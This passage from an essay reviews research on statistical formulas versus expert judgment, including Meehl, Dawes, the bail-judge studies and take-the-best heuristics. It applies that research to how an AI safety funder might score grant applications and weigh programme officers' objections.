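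Grove and Meehl describe one version of the count, in which a method won a study only if its lead was at least as large as 60% correct against 50%. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won eight, and the other 64 were roughly tied. The experts had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. Their experience and professional training made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians outperform formulas, but the eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common.

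*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covers only predictions by mental health practitioners. It draws 92 measurements of the difference in accuracy between statistical methods and clinicians from 67 studies across 56 years of research. In the most rigorous set of 48 measurements, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of these favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinicians. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

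Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, caution that the 136 studies covered medical and psychological decisions, and that the result may not extend to predicting horse races, the weather or share prices. Predicting whether a regulator will adopt a safety-testing standard seems at least as different from psychiatric diagnosis as those tasks are.

Experts sometimes beat formulas in medicine. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) cites a study in which an intensive-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. But the doctor had taken a history and examined each patient, so the two weren't using the same data. A later version, APACHE-III, beat such judgments at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. The foundation's dispute has a similar problem if the programme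 officers have met the training director and the analyst hasn't. Their preference for the training programme may then reflect better information, which the analyst should get from them before anyone argues about method.

### What the formula does better

One advantage of formulas is that they always weigh the same facts the same way, while a person might weigh them differently on two occasions. Psychologists tested how much this consistency matters by building models of the experts. They fitted a weighted sum to an expert's past judgments, matching them as closely as possible, and then used the sum in place of the expert. They set the weights using only the expert's judgments, without any data on outcomes.

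Dawes describes a study in which 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using 11 scores from a personality test. For 26 of the 29, a model of the psychologist's own judgments was more accurate than the psychologist. The usual explanation was that the model followed the expert's policy without the random variation in how the expert applied it.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan doubted that the policy deserved much credit. For each prediction task, they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes for four tasks. Dawes tested the fitted weights on cases that hadn't been used to set them.

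| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

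Random weights roughly matched or beat the models of the judges, and equal weights beat both every time. So the gain came mainly from adding up sensible factors the same way for everyone. The bottom row needs some caution, because the judges' 0.19 comes from only 23 students. The admissions committee kept changing its rating scale.

These results matter more to an AI safety funder than Burgess's do, because the funder could use equal weights this year without a record of past outcomes.

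Equal weights work because moderate errors in the weights barely change the ranking. Suppose two unrelated factors, X and Y, are on the same scale, and one person uses the formula X + 2Y while another uses 2X + Y. They disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of X and Y, yet their scores have a correlation of (1×2 + 2×1) / (1² + 2²) = 0.8. If X and Y tend to rise together, as test scores and grades do, the correlation is higher. Schuessler describes a study of 1,192 Minnesota parolees in which weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.92.

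Fitting weights to the data can still help when there are many cases. In the psychosis study, which had 861 patients, fitted weights reached a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Equal weights did better in the study of 111 students at Oregon, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns.

Kaufmann and Wittmann later gathered 35 studies of models built from judges' own decisions. Overall, the models predicted better than the judges, and their advantage was larger when the outcome was objective, such as a firm's actual sales. They found no clear sign that the advantage depended on whether the judges were experts. But many of the gains were small, and some were negative. Models of executives and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast advertising sales better than the staff and executives themselves, by 0.07 on the correlation scale. Models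 of managers who tried to predict which life insurance salesmen would succeed did worse than the managers, by 0.08.

Data preparation also affects whether a formula beats an expert. Dawes recounts a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and statistical models of their judgments were right 72% of the time, an apparent exception to the rule that such models beat the experts they are based on. A second researcher noticed that many of the financial ratios had a few extreme values. After he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled. A funder whose applicants request from $20,000 to $20 million would face the same problem if it included raw budgets in a score.

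Experts relying on intuition can also let a vivid but irrelevant cue outweigh a fact they know that predicts well. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers, whose recommendations the board almost always followed, rated each prisoner's prospects and dangerousness. None of their ratings predicted who would fail on parole in the following year (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula using three facts the interviewers also knew (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22. The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, because the men they thought most dangerous were less likely to be released and so to appear in the results.

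Interviews don't seem to help experts match formulas. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse against formulas when the data included clinical interviews. Even knowing someone well may add little. In 1934 a researcher in Illinois asked prisoners for their hunches about 150 fellow inmates they knew, on the theory that they would see things the files missed. By 1950 the hunches about 110 of the men could be checked. Schuessler reports that they were slightly less accurate than Burgess's score, though neither was much better than assuming the average for every man.

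Experts are still needed, because the ratings that go into a formula can take a lot of judgment. Grove and Meehl describe a study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia in which a scale combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations. Some of the ratings were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The researcher set the weights by judgment, guided by earlier studies. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%, even though the staff helped assess the treatment's results, which should have favoured them.

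Another study shows how much the choice of weights can matter when experts' overall judgments are poor. Pathologists rated biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features, and then rated the overall severity. Dawes reports that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but that a formula combining the nine feature ratings, with weights fitted to the survival times, did predict survival. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's table, models built from the pathologists' own judgments did no better than the pathologists. A funder without outcome data can't improve on its experts' judgments by fitting weights to outcomes.

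Formulas can also save experts' time. At the University of Oregon, a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the psychology department's admissions committee considered and later rejected, and none of those it accepted. The following year, Dawes tested this by telling his colleagues that the cut-off was in force while secretly letting through low scorers who seemed to have a special strength. According to Dawes and colleagues, nobody noticed, and none of these applicants came close to admission, because for every low scorer with a special strength there was a high scorer with a comparable one. The test shows that the cut-off agreed with the committee, not that it predicted later success, but a similar cut-off might help a funder with hundreds of applications and few staff.

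### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose there are N cases. The prediction for case i is pᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule S gives each prediction a penalty. The average score is

S_avg = (1/N) × [S(p₁, y₁) + S(p₂, y₂) + … + S(p_N, y_N)].

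Now sort the cases into groups with identical recorded data. Under Meehl's rules, everyone in a group must get the same prediction, p. If the event happens to a share q of the group, the group's average penalty is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

This expression contains no information about individuals, so the best prediction depends only on the group's base rate, q, and the scoring rule. With the Brier score, where the penalty is (p − y)², the expression becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast for each member of the group is therefore the group's base rate.

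Suppose a foundation has 100 grants with the same recorded facts, and 70 of the grantees finish on time. Forecasting a 70% chance for every grant gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A programme officer instead gives 50 grants a 90% chance and the other 50 a 50% chance. If she can tell them apart, so that 45 in the first group and 25 in the second finish on time, her score is 0.17. If 35 in each group do, her distinction does not predict which grantees finish on time, and her score is 0.25.

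When the officer is right, she beats the formula because she has noticed something that isn't in the data. The foundation can then add her rating to the data, and the formula will also score 0.17. An expert therefore has trouble staying ahead of a formula for long if she can write down her insight and it comes up often enough to count.

Recht's argument applies to the best possible formula, which may not be the one an analyst has. It assumes that the group's true rate is known, but that rate is known only afterwards. An analyst has to estimate it from past cases, and with few cases the estimate can be worse than an expert's guess. The argument also doesn't explain why formulas with random weights beat graduate students at predicting grades. Explaining that result requires Dawes's evidence that people are poor at combining facts.

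The argument for using statistical formulas depends on several conditions. Someone must be able to list the possible outcomes in advance and record the relevant data. There must be enough cases for an average to be informative, and the people who use the predictions must care about the average. Future cases must also resemble past ones.

A formula can go out of date within a few years, as Illinois's 1938 parole table did. The table was based on men released between 1925 and 1935. Among 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, a researcher found that violation rates had fallen at every level of the score, by about 13% on average. A study of 8,013 parolees confirmed that the table was out of date. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin fixed the problem by updating it every year with data on men who had finished their first year on parole. One year of data was enough because first-year violations were a steady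 share of the five-year total. Schuessler notes that the updated table predicted overall violation rates reasonably well, though this didn't guarantee that it beat predicting the same outcome for everyone.

Changing conditions are a problem for experts as well as formulas. Dawes and colleagues argue that a formula is easier to correct, since an analyst can re-estimate its weights from new results, while clinicians rarely keep careful records of how their predictions turned out. This argument holds only if new results arrive before the next decision.

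### Which AI questions meet the conditions?

Some predictions in AI safety look much like the ones Meehl studied, and others don't.

| Condition | Will a grantee finish on time? | What will the next model score on a benchmark? | Will AI cause a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes one can list | Yes | Yes | Yes, given a definition |
| Recordable data | Past projects, budget, referees' ratings | Earlier scores, computing power, dates | Some, of uncertain relevance |
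| Repeated cases | Dozens a year at a large funder | Many | None |
| Future like the past | Mostly | Until the pace changes or scores near 100% | Doubtful |

Grant completion is the easiest case. A foundation that makes thirty grants a year could have programme officers rate each applicant on a few factors, add the ratings with equal weights, and also ask the officers to forecast whether each project will finish on time. After three years it would have 90 results to compare with the sums and the forecasts. However, a project can finish on time and deliver every report it promised without doing any good.

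Benchmarks produce frequent, exact results, which provide plenty of data for fitting a trend. But the trend can fail the way the Illinois table did. If progress speeds up, a trend fitted to slower years will forecast scores that are too low, though frequent updating helps. Once models get nearly every question right, there is little left to predict.

The first problem in applying statistical formulas to AI catastrophe is the base rate. AI has never killed everyone, so a table of past outcomes would put the chance at zero until it was too late to revise. Hardly anyone believes the chance is zero, so people usually choose a broader reference class or reason about causes, and both take judgment that no outcome has tested. As Recht says, if future cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them reliably.

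Dawes would not accept this as a reason to go back to intuition. When critics told him that formulas might lose their advantage if the outcome were important and far in the future, he replied that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should get worse faster than people do. He is right that the critics bear the burden of proof when the methods are comparable. But a formula that is no worse than bad intuition can still be too inaccurate to decide where $1 million should go.

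Most estimates of AI risk are also Fermi estimates rather than the kind of formula that beat experts in these comparisons. Grove and Meehl discuss clinicians who predict in a similar way, by building a small causal theory of the patient. They argue that this requires a well-supported and fairly complete theory, access to the variables in it, and accurate measurements of them. They thought that no social science met any of these requirements. An actuarial formula doesn't need such a theory, because its weights come from past outcomes that unknown influences have already affected. The analyst who gives a testing standard a 10% chance of adoption has to allow for those influences herself. So the 136 studies don't justify her overruling the programme officers, and Grove and Meehl's argument is a reason not to rely on her chain of guesses.

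They offer more support for a scorecard with equal weights, but using one requires knowing whether each factor raises or lowers the chance of success, which is often disputed in AI safety. Suppose five unrelated factors predict success equally well. If an analyst mistakenly counts one of them double, the score's correlation with success falls by about 5%. If she gives one the wrong sign, it falls by 40%, and with two wrong signs it falls by 80%. Admissions officers can be fairly sure that better grades are a good thing, but funders can't always be as sure about a team's technical brilliance. Brilliant researchers may also make AI more powerful sooner, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the sign.

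The foundation could still use a scorecard for the parts of its decision where the signs are clear. Staff could rate both applicants on how well they know the people they need to influence, whether they have finished similar projects, and how realistic their plan is. The same rule would then apply to the officers' impressions of the training director and of the standards group's contacts. This should better rank the groups by how likely they are to do what they propose. The foundation would still have to judge whether an adopted standard is worth 200 points or 20, because studies of parolees or students can't provide that value.

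## When can expert intuition be trusted to overrule a formula?

A foundation that adopts a scorecard will eventually get a score that its staff think is wrong. Whether it should listen to them depends on what their experience has taught them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists from opposing camps, worked on this problem together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgments were often excellent, while Kahneman had run experiments in which people's intuitions were often wrong. They expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on most of the problem.

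"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and people need long practice with those cues and quick, unambiguous feedback. On this view, intuition is just recognition, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to define one.

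Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. These nurses see many sick babies, and they soon find out whether they were right.

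Stock pickers don't meet the first condition. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have bid up the price, so traders can learn little even from decades of practice.

Confidence doesn't show which of these situations an expert is in. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the pieces of information fit together, even if each piece is weak. A programme officer who likes a proposal, likes its director and hears praise from the director's friend has three impressions that agree, and may feel much surer than she should.

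Even when both conditions hold, an expert may not beat a formula. Klein's colleagues usually identified experts by comparing them with others in the same job, whereas Meehl compared experts with an equation. A clinician can therefore outperform every novice in the hospital and still do worse than the equation.

### The professor's broken leg

An expert who wants to overrule a formula needs a reason to think it is wrong in this particular case. Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare, so a sensible person who learned of the injury would abandon the prediction.

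A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because anyone can check it and its effect is obvious. An impression such as "the director seemed very good" is harder to check, and its effect is less obvious. People who are allowed to overrule a formula whenever they see an exception tend to make too many exceptions.

Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and 5 of its 30 errors involve a real "broken leg", a decisive fact the formula leaves out. An expert who overrules it in only those 5 cases gets 75 right. If she also overrules it in 20 cases where she wrongly sees a broken leg, she corrects about 5 more errors but spoils about 15 correct predictions. She ends up with about 65 or 66 right, fewer than the formula alone. With the same 5 real catches, she would roughly match the formula if she had about ten false alarms.

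Dawes and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a formula's answer and could change it. In the few settings researchers had tested, people did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, people tried to pick the winners of baseball's most valuable player award after learning that it had gone to the candidate from the higher-placed team 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have given 14 correct answers. Participants averaged fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often.

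In a business study, Blattberg and Hoch instead recommended "50% model and 50% manager". But their managers had information that the models lacked. Averaging the two forecasts is also safer than replacing the model's forecast with the manager's, because a manager's mistake then shifts the result only half as far.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

Bail hearings provide some of the best evidence from real decisions, because many American judges see a risk score and are free to ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in one large city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with a risk score, a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and facts that the score left out, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless.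 The judges went against the recommendation in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

The law required these judges to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. This narrow task makes the judges easier to assess than most experts, although nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released.

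Angelova and her colleagues avoided penalising judges for leniency by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Judges had detained some of those people, so the researchers had to estimate how the detainees would have behaved if released.

They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so judges on the same shift saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain score, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90% of the same group, and 13.5% commit misconduct. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone in the group would see a rate of 15%, and so would an algorithm that released everyone below that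 score. The researchers fitted a line to the figures for all the judges to estimate this rate, and repeated this for many different scores.

The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on that line. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the judges released most defendants, so the line doesn't have to extend far, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results.

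On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues could estimate these shares but couldn't reliably tell which judges were in the 10% who did better than the algorithm. A foundation with three programme officers and thirty grants a year would find it even harder to tell which officer's overrides to trust.

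Years of experience didn't separate the better judges from the weaker ones, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information outside the score. The weaker judges paid too much attention to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that pretrial staff noted in the report. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

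The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such drop. After a grantee fails publicly, an AI funder might similarly turn down the next few applicants who happen to resemble that grantee.

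### Forecasts that staff adjusted by hand

Companies that make or sell goods have a simpler version of this problem. Software forecasts demand for each product, staff adjust the forecast if they think they know better, and the sales figures arrive a few weeks or months later. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

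For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) also sat in on the meetings where managers approved these changes. They thought large adjustments did better because a forecaster who makes a big change will have to explain it if it goes wrong, so she usually waits until she has solid information. Many of the small changes seemed to come from people who wanted to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that managers change more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting, then get tired and accept the rest with little scrutiny.

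Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor record of upward adjustments. Staff expected too much from promotions and price cuts, and colleagues in sales encouraged them. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. All the adjustments together cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the three companies had made only the downward adjustments, they would have cut it by more than 20 percentage points.

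The retailer's adjustments looked very poor because its upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its staff often weren't forecasting sales. They were estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, and they called that number a forecast too. Something similar could happen at the foundation. The analyst estimates expected value, while a programme officer who prefers the training programme may be thinking about which group is least likely to embarrass the foundation. The two should check that they are answering the same question before anyone decides who is right.

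A larger analysis casts doubt on the idea that staff use good inside information. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments again tended to help, especially large ones. But the researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant facts missing from the software. More often, forecasters seemed to respond to cues that had little to do with future sales. So a large adjustment isn't proof that the forecaster knows something the software doesn't, even if large adjustments have a better record than small ones.

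These forecasters get clear feedback on every product, which should help them learn, but many companies fail to use it well. Fildes and Goodwin cite a survey in which 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Without such a record, a forecaster can see that she was wrong but can't tell which of her reasons misled her.

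### A trial in which the judge did better

The best evidence in favour of human judgment also comes from bail hearings. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history, and a second formula turns the result into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analysed preliminary data and found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

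In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial to examine what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. The judge disagreed with the formula's recommendation in 30% of cases when the score was hidden and in 24.5% when it was shown. In most disagreements, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge didn't impose it. The formula would have imposed bail on substantially more people who would have behaved well without it. For new violent crime, it would also have made more errors in total than the judge.

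No defendant in the trial had bail set by the formula alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the formula could have produced, given the data. The judge's advantage also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better only if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to set bail for someone who then doesn't turn up. If the two errors are equally bad, the data don't show whether the judge or the formula did better. When Ben-Michael and colleagues examined the judge's overrides separately, they found that these weren't necessarily correct.

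The two bail studies make different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and her colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their result is about who ranks defendants better. The Wisconsin study compared the judge's decisions with the formula's actual recommendations, which were harsher. A formula can rank defendants better than a judge does and still set the threshold for release in the wrong place. The studies also involved different scores and different judges, which may explain part of the difference in results.

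An AI funder should separate these two kinds of disagreement as well. If programme officers think the calculation ranks two applicants in the wrong order, the evidence from the larger city is a warning to them. If they accept the order but think the funding bar is too high or too low, they are disagreeing about how bad each kind of mistake is, and a better prediction formula wouldn't resolve that.

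*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research across several fields. It finds mixed results when researchers compare people with algorithms, at most modest effects when courts introduce risk scores, and little evidence about when overrides help. One detail supports Kahneman and Klein. In laboratory studies, volunteers who immediately learned whether each prediction was right did fairly well against the algorithm, while those who didn't were considerably less accurate. Judges rarely get immediate feedback, and they never get it for the people they detain.

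### Would the programme officers' objections pass?

The overrides with the best record tended to be large, and they more often lowered optimistic estimates than raised estimates. The better judges also seem to have used relevant facts that weren't in the score. The foundation's three programme officers gave two reasons for preferring the training programme over the testing standard, and only one of those reasons appears to draw on such facts.

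Their first reason was that the standards group knows hardly anyone at the regulator. The analyst can check this with a few phone calls, and it bears directly on her 10% estimate of the chance of adoption. It is less decisive than a broken leg, since groups without contacts sometimes persuade regulators. But if it halves the chance to 5%, the training programme comes out ahead. That would be a large downward correction to a number the applicants had good reason to exaggerate.

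Their second reason, that the training director seemed very good, is an upward adjustment based on an impression. If the director has already run two similar programmes and most of the students now do safety research, the officers should say so, and the analyst can include it. If they just liked her, the foundation should give their impression little weight.

Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise called a premortem, which could help produce reasons of the first kind. Team members imagine their plan has failed badly, then take two minutes to write down why. People find more faults with a plan when they treat its failure as certain, and the exercise lets them raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

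### Where AI safety staff can learn from experience

The two conditions suggest that the AI safety staff most likely to have good intuition are those who run experiments, though studies of nurses and bail judges don't show which staff have it. A researcher who trains small models may find out within hours or days whether a hunch was right, and she can do this hundreds of times. When she says that a result looks like a bug, her colleagues should probably check before they trust the result. But she learned her cues from particular models, and they may mislead her once the models change.

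A programme officer who has seen the results of a few dozen six-month grants may get better at spotting plans that will run late. But she sees outcomes only for the projects she approved, just as a bail judge sees only how the defendants she released behave. The foundation could partly fix this by funding a few small projects that the officer would have rejected and seeing how they turn out. That would cost some money, but otherwise the foundation would never learn whether her rejections were sound.

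Research casts doubt on experts' ability to judge people, which grantmakers often say is what they do best. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of many occupations in which experienced personnel selectors and college admissions officers were among the professionals who performed poorly. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. These findings are a reason to distrust impressions from an hour's conversation with an applicant. Someone who supervised the applicant for two years is in a better position to judge, because she has seen many times how the applicant's predictions and plans turned out.

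Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A respected funder who senses that a research agenda is about to grow can also make her prediction come true. Her grant pays for the first papers, other funders follow her, and students move into the area. The agenda grows as she predicted, but she learns nothing about whether it makes AI safer.

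Nobody gets practice at judging how much a research agenda reduces the chance of catastrophe, since there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. The closest task that Kahneman and Klein discuss is long-range political forecasting, where highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also point out that a financial analyst can be skilled at predicting whether a company will do well but have no skill at predicting whether its shares are underpriced, and that neither the analyst nor observers can easily tell where the skill stops. Similarly, a researcher who is usually right about which experiment will work may feel just as sure about which agenda will matter.

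So the programme officers' experience gives them no special authority to overrule an estimate of an agenda's effect on catastrophe. But the estimate may not deserve much deference either. The bail judges in the larger city were overruling a score that the city had tested on its own defendants and updated several times. The analyst only guessed that an adopted standard is worth 200 points, and nobody has checked that guess against outcomes. If an officer says that 200 is too high because companies would ignore the standard, the foundation should judge that argument on its merits.

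## When do simple rules beat complex models?

An analyst who doubts one of her guesses may replace it with a more detailed model. Instead of guessing that an adopted standard is worth 200 points, she could estimate its effect on each AI company, the chance that each one complies, and how both change as AI improves. Her model would look more like the real world, but whether it would predict better depends largely on how much evidence she has for the extra numbers.

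Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, explain the trade-off with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same model to many samples of past cases, bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A flexible model has little bias because it can match almost any pattern. But if we fit it to only a few cases, it also matches patterns that occur in them by chance, so its variance is high.

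Suppose a foundation wants to predict how late its grantees will finish. On average, research grants run 4 months late and policy grants 6, though the foundation doesn't know this. Individual grants vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 4 months, so the noise is 4² = 16. A simple model uses one average for all grants. It will tend to predict 5 months, which is off by 1 month for either type, so its squared bias is 1. A more flexible model uses a separate average for each type, which removes the bias but doubles the variance, because each average comes from half as many grants. The table adds up squared bias, variance and noise for both models.

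| Past grants of each type | One average | Two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 + 2 + 16 = 19 | 0 + 4 + 16 = 20 |
| 8 | 1 + 1 + 16 = 18 | 0 + 2 + 16 = 18 |
| 16 | 1 + 0.5 + 16 = 17.5 | 0 + 1 + 16 = 17 |

Research and policy grants differ, but with four of each, the foundation predicts better by using one average for all of them. With more than eight of each, it should use a separate average for each type.

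The foundation won't discover this by checking how well each model fits its past grants, because two averages always fit at least as well as one. Brighton and Gigerenzer show the same thing with London's temperatures in 2000. They drew 50 days at random and fitted increasingly flexible curves, with up to 13 adjustable numbers. As flexibility increased, the curves fitted those 50 days better, but their error on the rest of the year fell at first and then rose.

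Brighton and Gigerenzer describe a test of two ways to predict which customers of a clothing retailer, an airline and a music seller would buy again. A statistical model estimated each customer's buying and dropout rates from 40 weeks of purchases, and classified 75%, 74% and 77% of customers correctly over the next 40 weeks. Experienced managers used a simpler rule: they wrote off anyone who hadn't bought for a set period, such as nine months. Their rule classified 83%, 77% and 77% correctly.

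### Take the best

One of the most studied heuristics, "take the best", is a rule for guessing which of two options scores higher on something, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no facts about each option, which psychologists call cues. Someone first has to calculate each cue's validity, which is the share of past pairs it got right among those where the two options differed on it. If two cities differed on having a top football team in 10 past pairs, and the one with the team was larger in 8 of them, the cue's validity is 0.8. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe it, the rule then has three steps:

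1. Check the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Choose the option which that cue favours.

If the options match on every cue, the rule picks one at random. A funder's most valid cue might be whether an applicant has finished a similar project. If only one of two applicants has, the rule picks that applicant, however good the other's references are.

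In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take the best with multiple regression, which fits a weight for every cue, on 20 data sets. One question was which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half. They also tested equal weights, which Dawes had championed, and a version of take the best that checks cues in random order.

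| Method | Average cues used | Correct on fitted cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Random cue order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the cases used to fit its weights, but on new cases it did worse than both take-the-best and equal weights. The differences were small, with take-the-best getting three more answers right per hundred than regression.

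In *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, Collins finds it less surprising that simple rules beat regression, given how little data the regression had. The dropout data covered only 57 schools, so regression had to set weights for 18 variables using fewer than 30 schools, which nobody should expect to work. He has a point, but an AI safety funder may well be just as short of data, with 18 plausible reasons to like a grant and two dozen finished grants to learn from.

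Brighton and Gigerenzer later tested take the best against stronger competitors, including a neural network and other machine-learning methods. Each method had to pick the larger of two German cities using nine cues. Take the best was more accurate at almost every sample size. But researchers had been using German cities to demonstrate take the best since the 1990s, so the task was already known to suit it.

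Brighton and Gigerenzer also found that having fewer adjustable numbers doesn't fully explain why the take-the-best rule works. A "greedy" variant of the rule recalculates the validity of each cue using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. It has as many adjustable numbers as the original and fits past cases better, but it was worse at predicting which of two German cities was larger. Each recalculation uses fewer pairs than the last, so the order of the cues depends more on chance. The greedy variant predicted better than the original in an artificial environment where each cue mattered much less than the one before. Brighton and Gigerenzer therefore advise forecasters to test simple and complex models against each other instead of assuming that either will predict better.

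As a rough guide, Gigerenzer and Brighton say that equal weighting tends to do well when the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in outcomes, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. A foundation with a five-factor scorecard would meet the second condition until it had more than 50 finished grants.

### Dividing money equally

Investors have a much older simple rule: put the same amount into every asset. In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared this rule with 14 portfolio-optimization models on seven sets of monthly returns. They measured each method's return relative to risk, the value of its returns to a cautious investor, and the amount of trading it required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division.

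The optimisers fail because they need so many estimates. For 25 assets, the classic model uses 25 expected returns, 25 volatilities and 300 measures of how pairs of assets move together, and it treats all 350 estimates as exact.

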